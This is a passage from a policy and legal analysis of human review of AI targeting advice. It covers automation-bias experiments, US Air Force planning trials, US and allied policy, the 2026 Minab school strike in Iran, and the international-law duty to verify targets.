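The cadets were also much better at the task itself, getting 77% of practice answers correct compared with the public's 52%. The cadets' results count against Horowitz and Kahn's argument that the general public was a fair substitute for military personnel in this kind of identification. The gap in following wrong advice remained after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, so the study does not show what caused it. Five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill, and military training, selection or a more careful attitude could each have contributed. The cadets were volunteers, 45% of those invited, and took the test three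 years after the public did.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when it was still in training, while the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases. This is a reason for a headquarters to tell reviewers how each model performed in tests, provided the tests resemble the cases the reviewers will see.

The cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of rounds compared with 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. However, these figures may overstate how often people rejected correct advice. The paper describes the analysis as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but it counts 1,592 rounds for the public, about as many as all the easier rounds with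 AI advice. If it included rounds in which the AI agreed with the first answer, a person who kept a correct answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers also note that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

The experiment also tested only one kind of failure. Every participant looked at an aircraft and answered before seeing any advice, so the results could not show whether people miss threats because the machine raised no alert. In targeting, the equivalent would be a reviewer who overlooks a school because no model flagged it as a reason for caution.

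### When the reviewer can see more

In the harder rounds, participants had less time and one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so they could not always check whether the AI was right. They changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often than in the easier rounds. A reviewer with too little evidence has to accept the output or guess, and more time doesn't help if there is nothing else to examine. The Israeli officer who reported spending about 20 seconds on each target had more time than these participants, but a person's role in an armed group is much harder to check than the shape of a wing.

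A flight simulator experiment at MIT found that more evidence can also make review worse. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) describes the experiment, in which 18 airline pilots with an average of 15,200 flight hours each flew 36 landing approaches. Another aircraft was approaching a parallel runway 4,300 feet away, and at some point it turned towards them. In two-thirds of the approaches, a version of the collision-avoidance system TCAS issued a command to climb or descend.

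The system assumed that pilots would respond within five seconds and then pull up or push over with a set strength. Pilots did not follow about 40% of these commands closely enough to meet those assumptions. Many turned the aircraft as well or instead. Only 61% of those who reacted within five seconds flew the commanded manoeuvre, so slow reactions were not the main reason. Near misses were more common when pilots did not follow the command. Even so, these pilots kept 1,000 feet of separation more often than pilots who received no alert, probably because the alert drew their attention to the danger.

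Pritchett and Hansman also tried new displays that showed the other aircraft's approach path or put it on the pilot's main flight instrument. Pilots liked them and rated the combination 11 times better than the standard traffic display, but they followed TCAS less often and had more near misses when using the new displays. The researchers suspected that the displays led pilots to focus on how far the other aircraft had strayed sideways, while TCAS also took account of how fast the two aircraft were closing.

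Reviewers assessing a compound should choose extra evidence that might reveal an error, such as a patrol's report from people inside, rather than more images from the same camera.

### Showing the reason for an alert

Another remedy is to show the reviewer the rule behind the output. Pritchett and Hansman tested this with 12 people, none of them airline crew. Participants watched another aircraft on a parallel approach and pressed a button when they thought it was a threat. One type of alert went off when the aircraft crossed a fixed boundary between the two paths. The other used a more accurate rule that also depended on how fast the aircraft was converging. Some displays showed the boundary or the more complex alert zone.

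When participants could see the criteria, they reacted closer to the times of the alerts. This effect was statistically significant for the simple boundary alerts. For the better alerts, participants reacted fastest when the display showed the matching zone, but their reaction times varied too much for the result to be significant. Participants still missed some collisions with every display.

*Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997), the shorter paper on this experiment, warns that the method requires a rule people can understand quickly. A display could show that a compound is on the list because its probability passed 0.90 and its database entry is six months old, but it could not show a language model's whole reasoning in the same way.

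The paper also cites a survey from before the Überlingen collision in which pilots reported deliberately not following 24.7% of TCAS commands. Some could see the other aircraft or had heard its intentions over the radio, so they had reason to think they had information that TCAS lacked. Pilots may have checked a larger share of commands, because a pilot who checks a command and then follows it looks the same as one who obeys without thinking. Approval records in a headquarters likewise don't show whether someone checked a recommendation before approving it.

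### Showing the reviewer a second opinion

If one image model labels the compound military and another labels it civilian, showing the reviewer both labels seems sensible. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested the effect of a second opinion in three online experiments. Participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI model that was right on 15 of them. Some also saw another opinion, which could agree or disagree with the AI model's.

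In the first experiment, with 428 participants, the second opinion came from another person. It made participants less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong (over-reliance), but also more likely to reject it when it was right (under-reliance). The fall in over-reliance ranged from 0.26 standard deviations, when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI, to 0.44, when it usually disagreed. Under-reliance rose by only 0.14 to 0.22. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not change significantly.

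In the paper's regression results, a typical participant with no second opinion had about a 79% chance of following a wrong AI answer. If someone who usually agreed with the AI disagreed on that review, the chance fell to about 55%. The same disagreement reduced the chance of following a *correct* AI answer from about 87% to 67%. Participants evidently noticed the conflict but were not very good at working out who was right.

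Some of the dissenters were also poor advisers. The group that disagreed most agreed with the AI on only 6 of the 20 reviews. Since the AI was right on 15, an adviser with that record could have been right on at most 11. Showing such an adviser's dissent mostly adds doubt about correct answers.

The second experiment, with 516 participants, is closer to the case of two image models. Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinions came from another AI trained with a different algorithm, although people had written all of them. The label made no significant difference to how participants used the advice. Second opinions did not improve accuracy in any of the four groups that received them, and two of those groups were significantly less accurate than the group without them. In one of those two, the second opinions were labelled as coming from an AI and usually agreed with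 the first AI.

In the third experiment, 336 participants either had no second opinion or could ask for one. Just having the option produced the same mixed results as before. Those who asked followed wrong AI answers less often without rejecting more correct ones, but only if the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. Since these participants chose to ask, they may have differed from the others in ways the comparison did not capture.

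These findings don't justify hiding conflicts from an officer. Film reviews are a low-stakes task, the participants could not investigate further, and most spent only a few minutes on the whole experiment. An officer with an hour can find out why two models disagree. But the findings suggest that a message such as "Model B disagrees" is of little use without Model B's error rate, the evidence it used and a way to check the disputed point.

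Whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's advice may matter too. Participants who saw the AI's answer first usually accepted it when it was wrong, while those in the aircraft test, who had already committed to an answer, seldom switched to a wrong one. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, and some people would have misjudged the film reviews without seeing the AI's answer. But having a reviewer record a label for the compound before the software shows the models' labels takes little effort, and the record can also be used to measure how often the reviewer is right without them.

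### When the machine's plans are better

The strongest case for relying on machines comes from a series of US Air Force trials in 2025 called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the third trial, seven software teams worked with American, British and Canadian personnel on problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the plans people produced. People took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, while the software took less than a minute.

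If those figures held in real operations, a person who overruled the software would usually make the plan worse. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training, gave them about 20 pages of new material and put them under time pressure. One participant was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data and documents so that its software could use them. The human score therefore measures how people performed under stress on unfamiliar work, not how experienced planners perform in their own field.

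The Air Force itself judged which plans were viable. Its account omits the number of plans, the scoring criteria, the other tools' scores and the companies' names, and does not state whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. The 97% is the best tool's result, chosen after the trial, so a headquarters that bought one of the others might get much worse plans. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

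The second trial, held a few months earlier, had a less favorable result. The task was to match weapons and aircraft to targets. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said people produced three options in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the software's options would work. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gave the example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

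The Air Force's account of that trial rates the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" (Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*). Software can match humans and still produce faulty plans, since human plans have faults too. The account adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. The two trials therefore don't contradict each other. They also had different tasks and software, developers in the second trial had only two weeks to build their tools, and the headline figure from the third describes only its best tool.

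Speed makes review difficult even when the plans are good. In the second trial, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person who spent one minute on each of 6,000 solutions would need 100 hours. If 97% were valid, about 180 would still be faulty, and a reviewer who saw 32 good plans for every bad one might stop looking carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

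In practice, staff would review only the few plans they might carry out. They could also have ordinary software check every plan for known faults, such as using an infrared weapon in cloud, so that the reviewer could look for problems the software has no rule for.

### How a weaker reviewer can still help

A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine can still improve the result only if the two make different errors. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions about compounds and gets 10 wrong, and a reviewer working alone would get 30 wrong.

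| | Errors are independent | Reviewer repeats all the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs the reviewer objects to | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer objects to | 27 of 90 | 20 of 90 |
| Errors left if the reviewer's answer always prevails | 30 | 30 |
| Errors that pass if every objection puts the case on hold | 3 | 10 |

Letting this reviewer overrule the model would triple the number of errors. But if an objection only puts the compound on hold until someone obtains new evidence, the reviewer stops seven of the ten errors when the reviewer and the model fail independently, and none when they make the same errors. In the cost formula, *r* would be 70% in the first case and zero in the second, although the reviewer is equally accurate in both.

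The drawback is that 34 compounds are put on hold, 27 of them unnecessarily. When the decision cannot wait, as in a cockpit, the more accurate adviser should normally prevail.

The DASH figures don't show how well people would review plans, because writing a plan and finding a fault in one are different skills. An officer who could not produce a good strike plan in 19 minutes might still see at once that cloud would block the weapon's sensor. A fair test would give reviewers a mix of sound machine-generated plans and ones with known faults, then count how many faults they found and how many sound plans they rejected.

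A headquarters could do the same during normal work by adding a few fictitious compounds with known answers to the review queue, with safeguards to keep them off strike lists. Reviewers who knew that some cases were tests would have a reason to keep checking, and commanders could measure *r* instead of assuming it. If reviewers caught only one planted error in ten, commanders would know that a signature on the file was weak evidence that the compound was military.

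## What current policy requires, and what the 2026 Iran campaign showed

US policy is most specific about weapons that select targets by themselves. Software that only advises a commander mostly falls under general phrases about human judgement, which give an officer little help when one record lists a building as a barracks and another shows a school. Records conflicted in this way on the first day of the 2026 campaign against Iran, when US missiles hit a school in Minab that planners had on file as a military site.

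### Directive 3000.09 and its scope

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. It governs the development and fielding of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), published after the latest revision. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

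The directive requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The phrase does not require a person to approve each attack, and "appropriate" is too vague a threshold to program or audit.

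According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*, the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. It applies to a missile that picks out a truck in the compound's yard by itself, but not to three image models that label the compound before an officer orders a strike, even though their labels may have determined the officer's decision.

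Rosen and Anderson-Samways think policymakers neglected decision-support software because they assumed it leaves human judgement intact. They object that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it", which is close to Davidovic's argument about orchestrators. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to this software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software kill chain itself as a weapon system.

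Either change would have to define carefully which tools it covers. Nearly everything a targeting staff uses, including maps and databases, supports a decision in some way, and a weapons review for each program would take years. A narrower rule could cover only software that nominates or ranks targets, but it might leave out databases like the one where the failure at Minab began.

### The January strategy and the June memorandum

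In January 2026 the Pentagon released its *AI Acceleration Strategy*. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them. The strategy also requires the department to adopt the most capable commercial models within 30 days of their release, and leaves the method to later guidance.

A month is a short time to measure a model's error rate on military cases, and measuring how often it fails together with the other models on a platform takes longer. A priority rule or review threshold based on such measurements may also stop being valid when a new model replaces the old one. Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers had to go, but argue that rushed evaluation is self-defeating because operators learn to distrust and work around a model whose failures nobody has documented.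 They add that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

The Pentagon also adopted a policy that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. Under that policy, only the law and the department's own rules limit how the models are used, so gaps in those rules matter more than they did when vendors could also forbid uses by contract.

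On 5 June, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers AI across the national security agencies, including decision support. It directs the Pentagon to adopt systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to the Associated Press. This wording protects a commander's right to decide, but it doesn't specify which of two conflicting advisers the commander should believe.

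One of the memorandum's four pillars is assurance, which means making sure that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and complies with law and policy. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum assigns no office or money to this work, while repeating the demand to deploy new models within about a month.

The memorandum also ordered the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year, according to CSIS. The 90 days ended on 3 September. On 16 September, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still described the 2023 version as in force.

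### A targeting doctrine that is not public

The US armed forces' joint targeting doctrine is broader than the directive because it covers how they choose targets for any means of attack. Officials approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the text, and its report appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The document is unclassified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018.

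The doctrine says that in current practice "a human initiates actions". A new chapter on the future describes systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. If AI initiated a strike and the human monitor ran out of time to review it, the strike would go ahead, whereas under current practice it would not happen until a person acted.

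The same chapter acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revision took several years and that its additions on civilian harm were among the main changes. A Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement is compatible with the new chapter, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter concerns the future, but the two suggest different approaches to human control.

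### What Congress has required and what it is considering

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 deals mainly with testing. Section 1533 provides for a Pentagon team on AI model assessment and oversight, which is to develop a standard assessment framework. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing before that framework is ready, including tests of models that contribute to decisions on the use of force. The framework would also have to include testing models together to find errors they share.

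The 2027 bill could close part of the gap in Directive 3000.09. The House Armed Services Committee's version would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports. The committee was concerned that AI might generate target lists or operational plans. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change".

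By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a different one (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress called for "robust guardrails" in the final act.

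Negotiators were still working on a common text on 10 November (Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*). Later that month, members of Congress were pushing to add chip export controls to it, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 1 December 2026).

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). A bill that has not become law by then lapses, and the new Congress would have to start again.

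### Britain, NATO and the international processes

British and NATO texts have a wider scope than Directive 3000.09 but are less specific about the use of force. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, applies to AI across the ministry, not only to weapons. NATO's six principles of responsible use, which allies adopted in 2021, apply to all AI applications, including those that only advise. Under the accountability principle, "clear human responsibility shall apply". An ally can meet that condition by naming a responsible officer, even if the officer has no time to examine the AI's output.

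The international process on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produced a non-binding *Blueprint for Action* in Seoul in 2024, which calls for states to maintain appropriate human involvement. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed in a resolution that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. Both texts cover decision support, but neither gives targeting staff a procedure to follow when advisers conflict.

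States are discussing autonomous weapons in separate talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. Article 36, a British campaign group, urged states to begin negotiating a legal instrument on those weapons at the treaty's 2026 Review Conference. It also asked them to give specific attention to AI-led targeting, where it sees a pattern of more attacks with "scant human evaluation". Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) discusses Israel's automated tools in Gaza alongside autonomous weapons. A treaty limited to weapons that select their own targets would not cover most of those tools.

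### The first day of the Iran campaign

The campaign began on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about three times the daily average for the whole campaign. Kane and Chaudhry write that the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The published totals do not show how many targets an AI model proposed, how many of those proposals people rejected, or how many targets a person had already chosen before the software ranked them. The rejection rate would be the most informative figure about human approval.

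Staff used to take hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check that each one fitted the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, much of this work took minutes with Maven's help, according to people familiar with the Pentagon's review, cited by Bloomberg and then by Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The order for an overwhelming opening assault also cut the time available to finalise targets.

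*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report whose sources said that US Central Command's unit for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. One person checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have had 86 seconds for each. Staff can check targets in the weeks before a campaign, but one person could hardly have examined the whole list then either. Spending an hour on each target on the first day's list would have taken 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour shifts, which is a large but not impossible demand on a major headquarters.

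### The school at Minab

On that first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and its grounds, next to an Iranian Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

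The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. Some Pentagon personnel had reportedly known within hours that the missiles were American (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*).

The school's building had once been part of the military compound. The main targeting database did not reflect the change, although other records did. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, which relays reporting on the Pentagon's investigation, describes satellite images and an analyst's entry that indicated a change of use years before the strike.

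| Source | What it indicated | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Main targeting database | A military facility | Planners relied on it |
| Commercial satellite images, 2017 | Walls and separate entrances between the school and the base | Nobody updated the database |
| Commercial satellite images, 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings | Nobody updated the database |
| US analyst's entry, 2019 | Changes at the site | It stayed in a system with no link to the database |
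| Alerts in the target-development platform | Information on Iranian targets needed re-verification | Commanders set them aside, according to CNN |

The sources therefore conflicted long before the strike. But the analyst's entry and the database record were in separate systems, so no software compared them and no officer had to choose between them. More models reading the same database would not have helped.

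Analysts had further chances to correct the record. According to reporting on the investigation, someone reviewed the building again in later years without updating the main database. No civilian-harm team member reviewed the site before the attack. A casualty estimate might not have revealed the error, since it would have relied on the same record.

### The warning that commanders reportedly set aside

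The alerts in the last row of the table are the closest thing to a review trigger in the Iran reporting. They responded to the age of the data, not to disagreement between models, and they correctly flagged the data on this site as old. "It was obviously old info," one of CNN's three sources said. The sources said that commanders who wanted to move quickly set the alerts aside.

Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and left many fixed sites unverified. This was a defensible way to divide scarce analysts, since missile launchers move. The weakness was leaving unchecked fixed sites on the first day's target list. Under the cost formula, a ten-year-old record of a fixed site clearly warrants review. Commanders may have had military reasons to hit the base at once, but they could still have checked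 the neighbouring sites beforehand.

An alert that a hurried commander can dismiss is only advice. To work as a review threshold, it would have to keep the site off the strike list until someone had looked at recent images or a named senior officer had recorded a reason for going ahead. Checking a date is enough to trigger this kind of threshold, so it doesn't require AI or a measure of disagreement.

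### What part AI had

Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, old imagery and too much reliance on AI contributed to the strike, Bloomberg reported. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided to attack the school. Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that nothing indicated a fault in its software.

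This is a form of automation bias in which people miss a problem because no machine flags it. It differs from CNN's account, in which the software flagged old data and commanders overrode the warning. Both accounts could be true, since the alerts may have been in a different program from the one the staff were relying on, or different people may have made the two mistakes. Better software would help staff who were waiting for a warning, but not commanders who had overridden one.

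After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the new functions had already found some anomalies. That is encouraging, but no figure has been published for how many bad records they miss. They might also lead staff to rely even more on the software to catch errors, and they still couldn't check an observation stored in an unconnected system.

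In September, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to investigate military AI failures. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* describes their letter, which cites public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data at Minab. The letter also cites an operation to intercept a target that was cancelled after US Special Operations Command Pacific distributed intelligence that may have included information made up by an AI. The material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

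Nearly all of this comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not published its report. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was still going on. The House committee's 2027 bill would require the department to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also calls for its release. The published report could change the account of what the alerts showed and who dismissed them.

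### Whether approval is enough

Pentagon officials say commanders remain in charge of every decision and that AI gives them more up-to-date information. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's digital and AI chief, said in June that a new network of agents would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". The argument for speed is that an enemy with faster software could strike first, and that a launcher may fire or move before a reviewer finishes reading. David Deptula, the retired general who opposed a casualty limit of zero, also doubts that checks built for counter-insurgency would suit a war with China, which would be far faster and larger (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*).

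Not every commander considers approval sufficient. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI determining what to hit, but that people would need to be confident it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

Critics testified on 16 September at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission is a House body that examines human rights but cannot pass legislation. In its hearing notice, it named decision support systems and warned of an erosion of meaningful human control. Oliverio reported that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI shapes. The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. None was a serving official, so the hearing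 did not test the Pentagon's defence of its approval chain.

The Minab strike supports the witnesses on the narrow point. By every account people approved the strike, so a human was in the loop, as the Pentagon had assured, but the school was still on the list. The strike is weaker evidence that extending Directive 3000.09 would have prevented it. Requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over planning software might have changed nothing, since commanders did exercise judgment when they set the alerts aside.

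Rosen and Anderson-Samways make more specific proposals. They want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. At the pace of 28 February, that would have needed many more reviewers or a shorter target list. They also want a legal review of these systems, one named person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement, and logs that an auditor can read. Keeping a log takes far less time than a full review at every stage. At Minab, it could have recorded which alerts appeared, who dismissed them and what reason they gave.

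## Who is responsible when automated advice conflicts

Even if a log named the officer who dismissed the alerts at Minab, people could still disagree about who was responsible for the strike, because "responsible" has several meanings. A prosecutor would want to know whether anyone committed a crime. The children's families might want compensation from the United States whether or not anyone did.

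| Sense of "responsible" | Who answers | What someone has to show | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal liability of a person | An individual, in court | For most war crimes, a prohibited act committed with intent and knowledge | Conviction, or damages in a civil case |
| Responsibility of a state | The state | That its armed forces or officials breached an international obligation | Compensation or other reparation |
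| Military accountability | A member of the armed forces, to superiors | A breach of orders, rules or duty | Reprimand, loss of command, new procedures |
| Moral blame | Anyone who contributed, including civilians | That the person could and should have acted differently | Criticism, guilt, an apology |

The same event can have a different answer in each row. In October 2015 a US gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. US Central Command concluded that some of its personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because they had not meant to strike a hospital. It disciplined 16 of them, and none faced criminal charges. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

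A state is responsible for what its armed forces do even if no soldier is guilty of a crime, but families first have to learn which state acted. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* describes a 2015 air strike on a car-bomb factory in Iraq that set off a nearby munitions depot and killed at least 70 civilians. Nobody outside government knew until 2019 that the Dutch had carried it out. The Pentagon later worked with the Netherlands on shared standards for preventing and investigating such harm. It then dismantled its own programme under Defense Secretary Hegseth, though a spokesperson said it remained committed to those duties. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) calls for a war-crimes investigation of the Minab strike and warns that the cuts have left the military less able to investigate.

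The table's second column does not list software. According to Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, people remain responsible for legal judgements and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. They see this principle as difficult to apply because nobody may be able to explain how a complex system reached its output, and because many people, from designers to users, may each have contributed a little to that output (the "problem of many hands").

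### The duty to check a target

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on wars between states. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including the military ones.

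More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey are among those that have not. It therefore did not bind the United States or Iran in the 2026 campaign, or Israel in Gaza. Customary law, meaning general state practice that states accept as legally binding, still applies to them. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the duty to verify targets probably part of customary law.

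Wolf argues that the duty begins well before an operator looks at a screen. Staff first decide which kinds of person or object are lawful targets. They then choose a method for sorting potential targets, such as soldiers on the ground or a scoring program, and the features that will count. The next steps are to classify a particular person or building and then to locate it. Wolf uses the reports about Lavender as an illustration but does not assume they are accurate. A careless choice at an early stage can put many civilians on a list, and an operator with 20 seconds per name has little chance of removing them.

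An officer makes one of these early choices when deciding that two "military" labels out of three are enough. The words "those who plan" seem broad enough to include that officer, though this reading is untested for software settings.

The duty also limits how far a commander may rely on one system. In observations on its report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the ICRC notes that commanders must assess information from all available sources. It considers a single system's output unlikely to be enough to decide that an object is a lawful target, and it recommends designs that let users check an output against another source. If the two differ, the commander has to decide what the difference means in law.

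### What the law does with doubt

Under Article 50(1) of the protocol, soldiers must consider a person a civilian if there is doubt about whether that person is one. Under Article 52(3), if there is doubt about whether an object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as a house or school, is being used for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

Read literally, Article 52(3) covers doubt about how people are using a building that is known to be a school. Here the doubt is whether the compound is civilian at all, because the three image models classify it differently. A commander could argue that the presumption does not apply until that is settled. That would be a poor argument for attacking, because the duty to verify still applies, and so does Article 50(1) if there is doubt about whether the people inside are civilians.

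In July 2023, the Pentagon revised its *Law of War Manual* to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The manual had previously stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status, partly because enemies might exploit one. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, described the new presumption as a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. She added that commanders could still act quickly on a good-faith assessment.

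In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023), Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, criticised the change. They think it is unsettled whether the presumption is customary law, and that the new wording goes further than the treaty's members have accepted. Britain applies the rule only to "substantial doubt". Under Norway's manual, the degree of doubt is weighed against the consequences of not attacking. The US manual applies its presumption to every person and object but, according to a footnote, does not bring courtroom rules of evidence to the battlefield.

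None of these texts states the required certainty as a percentage. Another post in the series, Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision – Practical Concerns*, criticizes the manual, from the viewpoint of a lawyer who has to advise on strikes, for not specifying how much certainty overcomes the presumption when there is almost always some doubt about a target. Lawfare notes, however, that no authority claims that any doubt at all forbids an attack.

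### Whether one dissenting model creates doubt

The argument for treating a dissenting output as legal doubt is that doubt usually consists of mixed indications about a target. Nasu and Watts write that such indications trigger the presumption, and two "military" labels with one "civilian" label are mixed indications. The dissent is also more than speculation because it is based on an image of this particular compound. If a human analyst with the same record had written "civilian" on the file, few lawyers would advise the commander to ignore it.

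The argument against treating every "civilian" label as legal doubt is that disagreement becomes routine when there are enough models. As with a rule that requires all the models to agree, ten models with independent errors would leave most real barracks with at least one "civilian" label. Buying more models would then protect more enemy barracks. A commander could also remove the doubt by switching off the model whose output differs most often from the others, so the rule would encourage forces to use less information.

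A conflicting output is evidence, and how much doubt it should raise depends on how well the model that produced it distinguishes military from civilian sites. Both arguments go wrong if they treat the output itself as the doubt. Suppose a fifth of compounds are military and the models' errors are independent. Two "military" labels then give an 84% probability that the compound is military, and a "civilian" label from a third model of the same quality lowers this to 39%. If the third model is instead a poor one that returns "civilian" for 45% of military compounds and 50% of civilian ones, its "civilian" label lowers the probability only to 82%.

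A reasonable commander would need to know at least how often the dissenting model makes each kind of mistake on similar sites, and whether it makes the same mistakes as the models that outvoted it. The commander should also know what evidence the dissenting model used, how old that evidence was, and whether the disagreement is about the building or only about the trucks. Military decision-makers already have this problem with human intelligence. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* warns that giving too much weight to vague or wrong analysis leads to misplaced confidence in an identification.

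If nobody has tested the accuracy of the model that disagrees, the commander cannot know whether to take its output seriously, which is a reason to check again when time allows. If the target is a building and the commander has an hour to decide, a second drone flight is probably feasible, and the commander would find it hard to justify striking without one. If rockets are being fired from the compound at the commander's own troops, there is less doubt about the target and waiting is more dangerous.

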